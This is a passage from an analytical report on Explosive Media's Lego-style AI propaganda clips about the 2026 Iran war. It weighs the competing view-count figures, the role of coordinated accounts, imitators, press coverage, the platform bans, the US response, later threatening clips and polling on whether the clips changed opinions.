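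Using English let the group reach the largest audience and draw on the American arguments its jokes depend on. 404 Media pointed out that much of the most successful AI slop aimed at Americans already came from other countries, because advertising rates make American viewers more valuable. A trade had grown up teaching foreigners what Americans click on. The site saw this as one reason Iranian videos did well with Americans.

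Several researchers emphasise the videos' entertainment value more than their message. According to RRM Canada, the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, credited the humour with drawing in "politically uninvested people" who would otherwise have avoided anything about the war. Moustafa Ayad of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London-based organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, observed that anti-American messages now came from toy figures "who look like fun" instead of from Iran's leaders, according to ISD. His colleague Joseph Bodnar told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Standard, that platforms reward this mix of AI imagery and exaggerated anti-imperialism because it attracts attention and starts arguments.

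The videos also had a ready audience. Mahsa Aminolahi, an Iranian journalist, told Eurovision News Spotlight, to which she contributes, that the message was the same one she had heard growing up in Iran and only the packaging had changed. In her view, Israel's campaign in Gaza had made anti-imperialist opinion in the West louder, and Iran suddenly found that it shared a language with people who held those views. Social media feeds are good at reaching such people because they select videos based on what each user has already watched.

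The group's earlier videos give these explanations some support. Its Persian videos of June 2025 also appeared during a war and attracted little attention, so the war alone cannot explain the success of the later ones. But the language, style and intended audience all changed on the same day, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. Rap was not essential, because the 7 March clip spread without lyrics. The platforms hold the data that would settle the question. Outsiders are explaining hits after the fact, and similar videos may have failed without journalists noticing.

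### What the view counts measure

News reports often quote several very large figures for Iranian propaganda together, as if they all described the Lego-style clips. Only RRM Canada's do.

The figure of 145 million comes from Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026). Cyabra is an Israeli company that sells software for detecting fake accounts, so it has a commercial interest in finding them. The figure of 40 million comes from a second investigation, summarised in Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online*. The largest figure, more than a billion, comes from ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026).

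| Who counted | What | Where | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM Canada | Explosive Media's Lego-style clips | Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube | March 2026 | At least 83 million views, also described as users |
| RRM Canada | Lego-style clips, with an allowance for removed copies | Not specified | March 2026 | About 200 million users (estimate) |
| Cyabra | Pro-Iranian AI-generated or manipulated material, mainly fake war footage | TikTok, Facebook, X, Instagram | 28 February to 7 March | More than 145 million views |
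| Cyabra | Fake funerals, soldiers and grieving children posted by 47 accounts | TikTok, Facebook | Up to 23 March | More than 40 million views |
| ISD | Pro-Iranian posts from two networks with 41 accounts | X | 28 February to 27 March | More than 1.1 billion views |
| ISD | Posts from Iranian embassies and other official accounts | Not specified | First 50 days of the war | About 900 million views |

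Cyabra's figure of 145 million views covers more than 37,000 items, mostly fabricated scenes of Iranian strikes on Israeli cities, American aircraft carriers and the Burj Khalifa in Dubai. Some retellings wrongly attribute those views to Lego-style videos from tens of thousands of accounts. Cyabra never mentions Lego, and it stopped counting on 7 March, the day Explosive Media published its first Lego-style clip.

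Cyabra judged that 19 percent of the accounts were inauthentic and credited their content with just over 18 million potential views, about an eighth of the 145 million total. In its conclusion, however, it attributes all 145 million to the use of fake accounts.

The 40 million views were also of different videos. The 47 accounts posted realistic AI footage of military funerals, soldiers in distress and children mourning a parent. The Lego-style clips also show coffins under American flags, which may have added to the confusion.

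ISD counted everything that the two networks it studied posted in support of Iran, including plain text. The larger network's most-viewed post listed the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz, and the smaller network's was a false rumour that Netanyahu had died. The smaller network also shared some Lego-style clips, but ISD gives no separate figure for them. The BBC's statement, republished by MyJoyOnline, that people had watched AI propaganda "hundreds of millions of times" also covers much more than Explosive Media's work.

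Adding these figures would count some views twice. A fake missile video that one of the networks ISD studied posted on X on 5 March could appear in both ISD's total and Cyabra's first total. RRM Canada's 200 million presumably includes its 83 million.

Ranking the figures also wouldn't show which campaign did best. Cyabra's first count covers eight days, while ISD's count of official accounts covers fifty. The platforms also define a view differently. X counts a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, even if the user scrolls straight past. TikTok counts one when a video starts playing, which happens automatically. A billion views on X may therefore represent less watching than a smaller number elsewhere.

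RRM Canada also writes in one place that at least 83 million "users" viewed the videos and in another that the videos had 83 million "total views". The number of viewers could be much smaller than the number of views, since one person can watch several clips or the same clip several times. The labels on RRM Canada's graphs refer to views, which is also what platforms normally show the public, so "83 million views" is the safer reading.

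RRM Canada's estimate of 200 million is weaker than its count of 83 million. It reasonably argues that the true number is probably higher than 83 million, because platforms often removed the videos along with their view counts. But it doesn't show how it reached 200 million, a figure that implies about 1.4 missing views for every one it counted. It also describes the 200 million as users who saw at least one clip. If that means individual people, the number of views must have been even higher.

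These uncertainties affect RRM Canada's claim that the Lego-style videos were probably the most widely viewed foreign information operation of 2026. ISD's totals for the two networks on X and for Iran's official accounts are each several times larger than 200 million. RRM Canada may have been comparing people instead of views, or may not count an embassy's public posts as an "information operation", but it gives no comparison that a reader could check.

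It also misdescribes ISD's figure of one billion by attributing it to Iran's "broader AI-driven operations", including videos in the style of Pixar and the game *Minecraft*. ISD's figure covered posts of all kinds from two networks, and ISD found no evidence that either was state-backed, beyond the fact that officials and state media figures shared their content.

### How much the states contributed

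RRM Canada concludes that Russian and Iranian state media helped introduce the clips to a mainstream audience on 7 March but did little to sustain their spread. Its main evidence is that accounts located in Russia or Iran produced 4.38 percent of the 83 million views, or about 3.6 million, which RRM Canada rounds to 4 million.

RT may have played an important role at the start even though it accounted for a small share of views. If a Brazilian user found a clip on RT and reposted it, the 2.5 million views that followed would count as Brazilian, because the calculation is based on who posted each copy, not how that person found it. Explosive Media had almost no English-speaking followers, so 850,000 views from RT could have been decisive, though nobody can say what would have happened without them.

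The 4.38 percent figure is a less reliable guide to the rest of March, for two reasons. First, RRM Canada's graph of views by platform lists Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube but not X, where the known reposts by Tasnim and RT appeared. The BBC found that Iranian and Russian state media accounts on X regularly shared the clips with millions of followers. Second, the reposting continued well after the launch. NewsX reported that on 30 March RT posted a clip in which Iran dares a bandaged Trump to invade Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal.

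If the total leaves out X, a few popular posts there could change the result. RT's post, with 850,000 views, would alone raise state accounts' share from 4.4 to about 5.3 percent. To reach a quarter of the total, state accounts would have needed roughly 23 million more views on X, or 27 such posts, and more if views of other accounts' posts there were also counted. No source shows that their Lego-style clips drew that many, but a state account could do so with a single video. In April, a video in a different style from Iran's embassy in Tajikistan, in which Jesus strikes Trump and sends him falling into hell, drew 23.4 million views in just over two days, according to Eurovision News Spotlight.

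Location is also a poor measure of state control. An Iranian embassy in Tajikistan or South Africa speaks for Iran but posts from abroad. Explosive Media works in Tehran, so views on its own accounts might count as Iranian, and state media's share would then be even smaller than 4.38 percent. A virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country, could make the same accounts appear to be almost anywhere.

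Covert accounts pose the same problem, and Cyabra's findings at first seem to contradict RRM Canada's. Cyabra's first investigation found the same videos and captions on many accounts, repeated sets of hashtags and sudden bursts of activity, including 1,053 posts at 07:00 UTC on 5 March. One of the leading accounts claimed to be in Los Angeles, but Cyabra placed it in Iran. In the second investigation, one account published seven videos within a minute, and fake accounts then filled the comments to make the posts look popular to the recommendation software. The children's videos had the same dialogue and staging across dozens of accounts. Cyabra's *How Iran Uses AI-Generated Content to Manufacture the Illusion of American Military* (2026) traces hundreds of videos to two or three AI prompts.

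This is good evidence of large-scale copying, but Cyabra's case that Iran directed it is weaker. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, examined the same kind of weeping-soldier video and noted that creators can earn money from such videos through the platforms' payment schemes or by sending viewers to shops and scams. It found at least 11 accounts that mainly posted them, with 24.9 million views between them. Similar fakes had circulated during Russia's war in Ukraine. People copying a profitable formula would also produce identical scripts, although this explains the sudden bursts of posts less well.

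More importantly, Cyabra studied different videos, so its findings neither refute nor confirm RRM Canada's conclusion. Iran could have controlled every account Cyabra studied even if the Lego-style clips spread mostly on their own. Tabriz writes that thousands of accounts posting at the same moment pushed Iranian content into people's feeds, but he is describing social media in general and gives no figures for the Lego-style clips.

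ISD provides the only documented link between a coordinated network and the clips. It named the smaller of the two networks it identified Verified4War, because all 18 accounts had bought X's blue badge. The accounts presented themselves as news outlets, parodies of world leaders or affiliates of the US military, and 91 percent of their reposts were of each other's posts. One account, "Times of Iran News", had changed its name 69 times and received about 40 percent of the network's 370 million views. X's recommendations showed the posts to people outside the network, including ISD's analysts, who first saw both networks in their "For You" feeds.

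Verified4War shared, among other content, Lego-style clips that had first gained attention through Iranian state media. This supports RRM Canada's account of the launch but shows a gap in its account of what followed. RRM Canada would have missed this network both because the accounts were on X and because 14 of the 18 appeared to be in South or Southeast Asia. ISD could not tell whether the accounts' owners wanted to make money or help Iran win.

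Iran runs some covert accounts. PolitiFact reported that researchers at Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub had identified about 60 linked to the Revolutionary Guard. Their owners had posed as Latina women in Texas or as people in the British Isles, then switched to defending the Iranian government when the war began. It is unclear whether these accounts also shared the Lego-style clips.

RRM Canada is therefore probably right that most views in March came from outside state media. Even if it underestimated state media's share fivefold, the true share would be less than a quarter. But it has not shown that the remaining views were all spontaneous. An unknown number came from networks built to make posts look more popular than they are.

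### Imitators

The clips' success led others to copy them, which makes the view totals harder to interpret. The Iranian accounts PersiaBoi and Southern Punk made their own Lego-style videos. Al Jazeera reported that the Pakistani news outlet Nukta also made one before the talks in Islamabad on 11 April.

The most productive imitator may be Drew Ponder, a 40-year-old American. He told The Daily Beast in *How AI Satirist Turns MAGA Goons Into Lego Laughing Stocks* that his politics were closest to those of the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. He opposes Trump but does not particularly support Iran. His videos include "Strait Outta Iran", based on a song by the rap group N.W.A., and a version of the sea shanty "Drunken Sailor" about Pete Hegseth.

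Ponder was more open about his methods than Explosive Media. Working alone with ordinary subscriptions, he used Grok, ChatGPT and the music generator Suno to make the lyrics, sound and short video clips, then edited the results by hand. He said the hardest part was matching the sound to the picture. Each video took him an hour or two, and he planned to make at least one a day. Explosive Media, which had made the Lego style famous, needed most of a day per video and made two or three a week.

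Opponents of the Iranian government also borrowed the Lego style. Tabriz describes a video in which Mojtaba Khamenei, Iran's new supreme leader, and Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament, enter a tunnel of horrors before the public drags them out and forces them to flee.

Counting videos by their appearance would put all of these in one total. A view of the Khamenei video would then count as a success for the propaganda it attacks, and a view of Ponder's shanty would count as Iranian influence on Americans, although Ponder is an American who was entertaining other Americans. RRM Canada noticed a growing number of imitators, but its figures refer sometimes to "Explosive Media" videos and sometimes to "AI Lego-style" videos, so it is unclear whether they exclude the imitators.

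Videos by other makers probably had a modest effect on the March count, because Nukta's video and Ponder's known war videos refer to events in April. Any total for April or later would have to separate far more makers. The March count may still include views of another maker's work, because the origin of the 7 March clip is disputed. At the end of March, bne IntelliNews' *Iran fights propaganda war with Lego Trump and AI rap* (2026) still credited an early Lego-style film to the state-run institute Revayat-e Fath, and reported tens of thousands of likes and shares for it. If the institute made the clip that GB News and others copied, some of the 83 million views belong to it rather than to Explosive Media.

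### The role of the press

Coverage by the BBC, CNN, The New York Times and others helped the clips spread, according to RRM Canada. Lawrence Cline, the retired intelligence officer, wrote in Small Wars Journal that journalists often treated the clips as a novelty. Few reports included a whole video, he wrote, but most repeated its main themes and so indirectly reinforced the message.

HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media monitor, made the criticism more sharply and named specific outlets. It accused The New Yorker of deference for letting the group call itself "student-led" and "totally independent" and for presenting its motives as pure. It found New York Magazine's profile, by the Iranian media specialist Narges Bajoghli, better informed about the makers' links to the state but still largely admiring. It considered the BBC more critical, but noted that the BBC called the spokesman "savvy"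 and quoted experts who praised the videos' sophistication. In its view, only CNBC simply described the clips as propaganda.

Part of this criticism is fair. The New Yorker's profile appeared on 2 April, ten days before the BBC reported that the Iranian government was a customer, and readers who saw only the profile would have been misled about the group. Praise can also help the makers directly. According to RRM Canada, one message of the campaign is that Iran has "won the propaganda war", and in late March 404 Media ran an article headlined "Iran Is Winning the AI Slop Propaganda War". The article itself called the spread of AI slop a disaster, but many more people see a headline than read the article.

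The admiring profiles can explain at most part of the clips' reach, because the 83 million views RRM Canada reported had all accumulated by the end of March, before The New Yorker published anything about the group. Earlier news reports may have contributed. Some people clearly discovered the clips through the press, and some journalists clearly covered them because they were already popular, but nobody has measured how many did either.

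The strongest argument for covering the clips is that reporters obtained information the clips don't contain. In response to the BBC's questions, the spokesman made an admission about his government customer, made claims about the airman and defended the blood-drinking image. People who had already seen the clips in their feeds could not have learned this without the coverage. Even HonestReporting approved of CNBC's report, so it objected to the tone of the coverage rather than to coverage itself.

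Calling the clips skilful can be reasonable, because a reader who hears only that they are crude lies will not understand why millions of people watched them. It is more useful to distinguish reporting on a clip from republishing it. A written article with a still and a correction adds nothing to the clip's view count. When GB News put the whole film on TikTok, each play spread it further, whatever the caption said.

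## Account removals and government responses

YouTube removed Explosive Media's channel in the spring of 2026, and Instagram blocked its account for several hours. The group's accounts on X, TikTok and Telegram were still open in mid-April, but X locked the group out in July. Iran accused the United States of censorship over the YouTube removal, while most Iranians had no access to the internet.

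### What the platforms did

Reports date the loss of the YouTube channel anywhere from 27 March to 12 April, probably because the group lost it twice. A YouTube spokesman told the news agency AFP that the company had suspended the channel on 27 March, according to The Star's *YouTube suspends pro-Iran channel posting Lego-style clips mocking Trump* (2026). Combs's *Iran-linked AI Lego video account removed by YouTube* (2026) reports that by 10 April the group was complaining on X that the channel "just got taken down again". The word "again" implies that the channel had come back or that the group had opened another. The Jerusalem Post also describes a suspension on 27 March and a later removal. Small Wars Journal gives 12 April, which is too late, because Combs's article had appeared two days earlier.

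Instagram blocked the group's account for several hours on Thursday 9 April before restoring it. "Look, we survived the ban," the group told its followers. A week later AFP cited American reports that Instagram had taken the account down, and noted that another account in the group's name was active. Those reports may have misdescribed the same short block, since The National (2026) found the group's account running on 16 April. Thoma linked in July to the same account name that appears in RRM Canada's March screenshot, so the group either kept its original account or recovered the name. Meta, which owns Instagram, did not answer AFP's questions.

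### Spam or violence

The group said YouTube had accused it of "violent content", but YouTube said it had terminated the channel for "violating our spam, deceptive practices and scams policies". Middle East Eye's *YouTube removes pro-Iran channel producing anti-Trump videos* quotes a slightly longer version of the statement, but YouTube does not say in either version what the channel had done.

YouTube's *Spam, deceptive practices and scams policies* is a broad rule that bans practices that "take advantage of the YouTube community" and videos meant mainly to trick people into leaving for another site. The National's examples from the policy include misleading thumbnails, comment spam, unauthorised use of other people's material and financial scams. The policy also covers links to other sites and spoken instructions to visit them.

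Parts of this could conceivably apply to Explosive Media. It asks for donations in cryptocurrency, which is not a scam but might attract a reviewer's attention. A state-linked group that calls itself independent might also count as deceptive. YouTube did not publicly accuse Explosive Media of running a scam or misrepresenting its independence.

Both stated reasons may be genuine. YouTube could have cited violence in an early notice, then cited spam as the final reason after the review it mentioned. The group put "violent content" in quotation marks, as if quoting a notice, but it doesn't seem to have published one.

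Other people's copies of the clips, which AFP described as widely shared, stayed on YouTube. This fits the spam explanation better than a violation of a rule on violence, because most of the copies would have broken that rule too, while a spam rule can apply to a single channel's behaviour. This is only modest evidence, because YouTube misses many violations and makes allowances for news and commentary.

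YouTube still hosted some supporters of the Iranian government. In June the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported that these included people under US sanctions for supporting the Revolutionary Guard, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Youtube platforming members sanctioned by US for supporting IRGC, TTP says*.

The group asked on X, "Seriously! Are our LEGO-style animations actually violent?" They do depict violence, but apart from scenes such as Netanyahu drinking blood, little in the spring clips would look out of place in a children's adventure film. If YouTube did call the channel violent, the group had a reasonable complaint, though it said less about spam.

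### Iran's protest and its own internet shutdown

Esmaeil Baqaei, the foreign ministry spokesman, criticised YouTube's ban on the group's channel on 13 April in a post on X, which The Express Tribune's *Iran criticises YouTube ban on LEGO-style war satire channel* (2026) quotes at length. He wrote that the purpose was "simply to suppress the truth about their 'illegal war' on Iran". He also found it remarkable that the country of Pixar, DreamWorks and Disney would close an "independent" animation channel that had grown "organically". A day or two earlier, however, Mr Explosive had told the BBC that the Iranian government was a customer.

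Baqaei posted on a platform that Iran has blocked for years. Most Iranians could not have watched the YouTube channel either. By 10 April the wartime internet blackout was in its 42nd day and had cut off about 99 percent of the country. NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, called it the longest national blackout on record and said the authorities had "whitelisted" chosen users to "deliver alternative narratives to the outside world".

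The Iranian government says the blackout prevents the spread of misinformation. Critics say it provides cover for violent crackdowns. RTÉ said Iranian officials make full use of free speech on foreign platforms while denying their own people access to those platforms.

YouTube removed a political channel during a war without naming the offence, which left people to guess at its motive. Iran's hypocrisy does not make that decision right, but Iran's own restrictions limited viewers far more. An American could still watch the same clip on X, while an ordinary Iranian had almost no lawful way to reach either X or YouTube.

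### Whether Washington asked for the removal

Lawrence Cline, the retired intelligence officer, wrote in Small Wars Journal that it "might be fair to assume" that the American government had quietly encouraged YouTube to remove the account. Baqaei implied much the same thing, but neither man offered evidence. The idea isn't absurd, since American officials have asked platforms to remove material before and this administration had a motive.

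The clips remained on X, which Cline found "somewhat curious". At the end of March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable telling American diplomats to counter anti-American propaganda by using X and working with military psychological operations units. Satter (2026) describes the cable, which Reuters saw, in *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight ‘anti-American propaganda’*. Klonick (2026), in *The State Department’s X Directive and the End of Platform Independence*, notes that the cable called X an "innovative" tool and argues that such an endorsement of a named company would have been unthinkable until recently.

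If officials were privately arranging removals, X would have been an obvious platform to ask. They may have asked and been refused, so government pressure on YouTube remains possible, but nobody has produced a message, a witness or a statement from YouTube that points to it. Rubio's cable can't have prompted YouTube's first suspension, because he signed it a few days later.

### Whether the removals worked

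Nobody has published viewing figures from before and after a removal, so the evidence on whether removals reduced viewing is indirect. AFP judged that the YouTube ban had limited effect because other creators kept sharing the clips on the platform, but it gave no figures. Explosive Media promised on Telegram that the animations would "keep coming, stronger than ever".

According to RRM Canada, the group opened many of its accounts after its early success in March, to reach more people, so they are not evidence that bans drove it to new platforms. Having several accounts still meant it could keep publishing after losing YouTube, which brought in fewer views than TikTok.

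YouTube first acted on 27 March, so most of the tens of millions of views that month probably came before the suspension and are weak evidence of the bans' effect.

The ban still deprived the group of its archive and subscribers on the world's largest video site, where people who searched for the clips would find other accounts' copies. On 15 April, the day AFP reported YouTube's explanation, the group asked its Telegram followers for donations in the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Solana. Six days earlier, the Associated Press had published the group's claim that its members were volunteers who covered their own expenses. The appeal mentioned production costs, and The National's account of it does not connect the shortage of money to the ban.

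The ban also brought publicity. France 24 covered it in a segment of its fact-checking programme, and Asia Pacific Report's *Iran trolls Trump with AI-generated LEGO video* passed the segment on to readers in New Zealand and the Pacific. Some people must have first heard of the clips because YouTube removed them, but it is unknown whether they outnumbered the viewers the group lost.

The clearest figure comes from July, when the group said X had removed a clip "after 1.9M views". If that is accurate, X acted too late to stop the clip from spreading widely. But those views came before the removal, so they aren't evidence that it enlarged the audience.

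### The American government's response

The administration said little publicly about the clips. The White House dismissed Iran's propaganda as having "no basis in reality", and Sarah B. Rogers, the under secretary for public diplomacy, criticised the ideology of one video on X. Rubio's cable went further, directing embassies and consulates worldwide to run coordinated campaigns against foreign propaganda.

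Politico obtained State Department cables, dated 15 April, about the war's effects in Bahrain, Azerbaijan and Indonesia. In them, American diplomats warned that the war was putting security ties at risk and damaging America's reputation, especially among Muslims, according to AllSides' *Diplomatic cables show Iran war is damaging US on multiple fronts* (2026). Aaj News' *Iran war damaging US reputation and partnerships globally* adds that the diplomats described a fast Iranian campaign of bots and memes, and said American embassies could mostly share only messages that headquarters had approved in advance.

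Cline read the cables as a request for a more active response. The cables were about Iranian messaging as a whole, and the Lego-style clips were one part of it. Still, the complaint about approval helps explain why the United States had trouble answering the clips. Explosive Media could make a film in about a day, so an embassy that had to wait for Washington would often reply after people had moved on.

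Iranian embassies seemed to have far more freedom. Cline thought they were almost competing to post the catchiest meme, but could not tell whether Tehran gave them common themes. The embassy in Thailand posted an imitation Trump campaign poster that read "TRUMP $20.28", with "per gallon" in small print. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that engagement with the embassies' accounts had risen thirtyfold from its prewar level, according to To Vima.

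In April 2025, Rubio closed the State Department's Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference office, saying that it had censored Americans. Cline believes the closure "almost certainly" made a unified response to Iran harder.

That is plausible, though he gives no example of what the office would have done. It specialised in exposing foreign operations, but these clips were openly pro-Iranian. It could have helped investigate who was behind them, as RRM Canada did. Even then, the embassies would still have had to clear their posts with Washington.

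The administration was also dismantling Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, RTÉ noted. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told RTÉ that Iran would continue to dominate online unless the administration learned "a few important lessons very quickly". The Milwaukee nurse who makes Lego-style videos said such cheap campaigns forced the United States to spend billions on counter-propaganda, according to NEWSru.co.il, but the embassy cables describe a much weaker American effort.

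### The Lego company

By 16 April, neither Lego nor Warner Bros, the studio behind *The Lego Movie*, had replied to The National's questions about the clips. The headline of another article by Combs described Lego as treading "gingerly".

One X user joked that Iran did not have to obey American copyright law. This is partly true, because Iran does not belong to the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, and a court order would be almost impossible to enforce against an anonymous team in Tehran. But American platforms respond to copyright complaints, so Lego could have asked them to remove the clips, though the makers might have argued that the clips were parodies. YouTube's statement did not mention a complaint from Lego.

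The company had commercial reasons to stay quiet. A legal fight would have brought more headlines linking its name to missiles and Jeffrey Epstein, and would have let the group present itself as the victim of a large corporation.

### Clips after May

The spring songs had a gentler tone, but after fighting resumed on 8 July, Lego-style clips about revenge appeared, some aimed at named Americans.

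The most notorious video followed the death of Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican who had long favoured military action against Iran. Rumours spread that Russia or Iran had poisoned him. The political commentator Pakman (2026) wrote in *A really bad weekend is becoming a terrible week* that official medical findings showed Graham died naturally of an aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery.

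Explosive Media's clip, dated 12 July, encouraged the rumours. The Jerusalem Post, which watched it on Telegram, describes a cloaked figure frightening Graham at home until he has a fatal heart attack. An ambulance takes him away, and a medic ticks "Lindsey" off a list; the next name is "Laura". The caption read, "Who's next?" The newspaper interpreted the clip as a claim that Iran had killed Graham. The figure could also be Death, but the checklist suggests a planned series of killings.

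Laura Loomer, a far-right commentator, wrote on X that she believed the clip was a death threat against her. She had good reason to take it seriously. The list gives only a first name, but the group put it right after a dead man's name, beside a question about who would be next, while Iran's leaders were promising revenge for Khamenei. There is no evidence that the clip reflected a plot. X removed it and locked the group's account.

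Loomer said the group then published another video, "Bullseye Loomer", but The Jerusalem Post relied on her account, and it may be the Milwaukee nurse's video about her. The clip with the checklist is more certain to be the group's, because the newspaper saw it on the group's own Telegram channel.

On 13 July the group made Lego figures of four more supporters of Trump and Israel: the broadcasters Mark Levin and Ben Shapiro, the Republican donor Miriam Adelson and the congressman Randy Fine. The Jerusalem Post described this as a threat too. All four are Jewish, as is Loomer. Their prominent support for Israel could explain the choice, but the list makes it harder to dismiss the earlier complaints of antisemitism. It also changes the answer to the group's April question to YouTube about whether its animations were violent.

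Other Iranian outlets took up the same theme. Al Bawaba's *Trump is BJ queen, wears baby diaper* (2026) describes a Lego-style revenge video, credited to the news agency Tasnim, in which Iranian soldiers parachute down and chase Trump. In another clip, an Iranian watches Trump in his pyjamas through a window, suggesting that his guards cannot keep Iran away. Al Bawaba does not name Explosive Media as the maker of either video.

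In Thoma's article, the interviewer told the group that Greek campaigners against the American base at Souda Bay, in Crete, had also begun making similar videos. The group replied that it loved them all.

Explosive Media was still working in Tehran when CGTN interviewed it on 30 November, according to Gooya News. On 2 December, Iranian state television reported that the group was included in a publication on the world's 500 most influential Muslims. Press TV's *Iranian animation studio explosive media featured in World's 500 Most Influential Muslims* (2026) said the group had gained international recognition for its animations about the war.

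## Whether the clips changed opinions

Explosive Media's clips drew tens of millions of views in March alone, but there is progressively less evidence that viewers liked them, believed them or acted on them. Some people clearly liked the clips, though no survey shows how many. Pollsters measured what Americans believed about the war but apparently never asked whether they had seen the clips. There is almost no evidence that anyone acted on the clips.

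Neil Lavie-Driver, an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, told the Associated Press that Iran's goal was to create enough discontent with the war to "force the West to cave in". That would require voters or soldiers to think or behave differently. McNeil, who reported the remark in April, added that it was unclear how much influence the memes had had, and it is still unclear.

### Signs of approval

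According to Tabriz, the lead singer of The Strokes told the crowd at Coachella that the videos "have more facts than local news" and complained that YouTube or the government was deleting them. RTÉ quotes a TikTok user who said that "getting my news from Lego videos wasn't something I expected this year", though the user may have been half joking. The TikTok commentator who repeated the uranium story as fact is a better example of someone believing a clip. Protesters also used images from the clips at the "No Kings" marches.

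None of these examples shows a change of mind, because nobody recorded what these people thought before they saw a clip. The marchers already opposed Trump strongly enough to protest. The examples are also a poor guide to the wider audience, because enthusiastic viewers post about a video while indifferent ones only add to its view count.

A pollster could have measured approval properly by showing a clip to a representative sample, as the polling company YouGov did with three AI videos that Trump had posted. Only 36 percent of Americans said they had already seen the one in which he drops sewage on protesters from a jet, and 70 percent disapproved of it once YouGov showed it to them. A similar survey on the Lego-style clips would have measured how many Americans had seen them and how many liked them, but not whether the clips changed their political opinions.

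### Why the format might persuade

Most explanations for the clips' popularity also suggest how they might persuade people. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's point about humour may be the most important, because people who avoid war news probably have the weakest opinions about the war and so might be the easiest to influence. But they may also be the most likely to laugh at the clips and then forget them.

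Irina Tsukerman, an information warfare analyst, shares Lukasz Olejnik's view that the toy look lowers viewers' guard. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Why Iranian Propaganda Is Getting Uncomfortably Good*, she argues that it evokes nostalgia before viewers fully notice the politics, and that satire lowers "emotional resistance" more effectively than open ideology does. Neither offers measurements. The theory also fits the clips imperfectly, since the film of 7 March makes its politics obvious from the start by opening with Trump, Netanyahu and Satan beside an Epstein album.

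Daniel Butler argues that toy bricks make suffering more shareable, which explains the clips' reach better than it explains any change in viewers' beliefs. The bricks might even weaken the message, because a toy bombing is easier to look at than a real one and may be easier to forget.

This softening also drew a moral objection from Cardinal Blase Cupich, the archbishop of Chicago, who said that this kind of content contributes to "cheapening the value of human life", as Tabriz reports. His objection holds whether or not the clips persuade anyone, and it applies at least as well to the White House posts that mixed real missile strikes with SpongeBob. Iran's Mehr News Agency instead welcomed the arrival of the "innocent world of children" in the battle of narratives.

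The music may have helped in a different way, by making a foreign government's complaint sound like a domestic one, since rap has long been used to protest American power. This is also untested. Word In Black called the result "hip-hop-aganda" and objected that the makers were using a Black American art form, rooted in hardship and poverty, as a "delivery device".

*How Iran turned Lego videos and social media memes into weapons*, a commentary for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, argues that the clips ridicule Trump's threats as tantrums rather than trying to refute them, so that audiences expect absurdity from him before he speaks. It says only that the tactic appears to work "in the narrow sense that the content travels".

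Darren Linvill, like Narges Bajoghli, stresses the use of grievances Americans already had, and he thinks Iran is putting its full effort into exploiting them. Max Lesser told RFE/RL that much of the messaging is meant for Americans who already oppose the war or Trump.

Cory Alpert, a former member of the Biden administration, studies AI and democracy at the University of Melbourne. In *AI propaganda memes are the unexpected frontline of Trump's war with Iran*, Alpert (2026) argues that the clips give viewers "a new ally in their fight" rather than trying to convince them of anything new. Alpert considers this perhaps the most powerful form of propaganda. If Alpert is right, the clips probably converted few people. Their effect would be hard to detect in a simple count of supporters and opponents, because an opponent of the war who becomes angrier is still one opponent. Polls that separate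 strong from mild disapproval are a better test.

### Polls before and after the clips spread

More Americans opposed the war than supported it before Explosive Media published its first Lego-style clip on 7 March. In a survey of 20 to 23 February, YouGov (2026) found that 49 percent opposed an attack on Iran and 27 percent supported one. When the bombing began, support rose to 41 percent and opposition fell to 43 percent, according to a YouGov survey that ended on 2 March.

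Republicans seem to account for much of that rise. Brookings' *Most Americans say the Iran war is bad for America* (2026) compares a University of Maryland poll from early February, in which 40 percent of Republicans backed a possible war, with a poll from early in the war, in which 77 percent supported it. The two polls are not strictly comparable, but the large gap suggests that a president can move his own party quickly.

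Other early polls were worse for Trump. In a CNN poll that ended on 1 March, 60 percent disapproved of the decision to take military action, according to *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026), a University of Maryland review of polling from March and April. In a Marist poll that ended on 4 March, 56 percent opposed military action, about the same share as in January (Marist Poll, *War with Iran, March 2026*, 2026).

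A few pollsters later repeated their questions. The Pew Research Center asked about the war in the second half of March for *Americans Broadly Disapprove of U.S. Military Action in Iran* (2026) and again a month later for *Americans remain critical of Trump administration’s approach to Iran* (2026). Marist Poll returned to the subject at the end of April in *President Trump While at War, May 2026* (2026). The Chicago Council on Global Affairs had asked in 2025 about Iran's role in the Middle East, so Smeltz and El Baz could compare answers from before and during the war in *Americans Say the Iran War Is Bad for the United States* (2026).

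| Pollster | Answer | Earlier survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Disapprove of Trump's handling of the conflict | 61% (16–22 March) | 62% (20–26 April) |
| Pew | Strongly disapprove of it | 44% | 45% |
| Pew | Using force was the wrong decision | 59% | 59% |
| Pew | The military action is not going well | 45% | 51% |
| Marist | Disapprove of Trump's handling of Iran | 54% (2–4 March) | 60% (27–30 April) |
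| Chicago Council | Iran plays a negative role in the Middle East | 82% (June 2025) | 82% (1–3 May 2026) |

Between Pew's two surveys, the group released "One Vengeance for All" and the ceasefire clip, and news organisations around the world covered its work. Disapproval of Trump's handling of the war hardly changed. Strong disapproval hardly changed either, which counts against the idea that the clips made existing opponents much angrier. The only clear change was that more people thought the war was going badly. That was a theme of the clips, but people could also reasonably have concluded it from the news, since the strait was still closed and the Islamabad talks had failed.

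Marist's first survey is more useful in one respect, because it ended three days before the first clip. Disapproval then rose by six points, slightly more than sampling error would normally produce. About half of the rise matches a fall in the share who were unsure. The clips could have contributed, but there are more obvious causes, such as petrol prices, which rose by more than 30 percent after the war began, according to Smeltz and El Baz. In Marist's April survey, 81 percent said the price of petrol was straining their household budget, and 63 percent put a good amount or a great deal of the blame on Trump.

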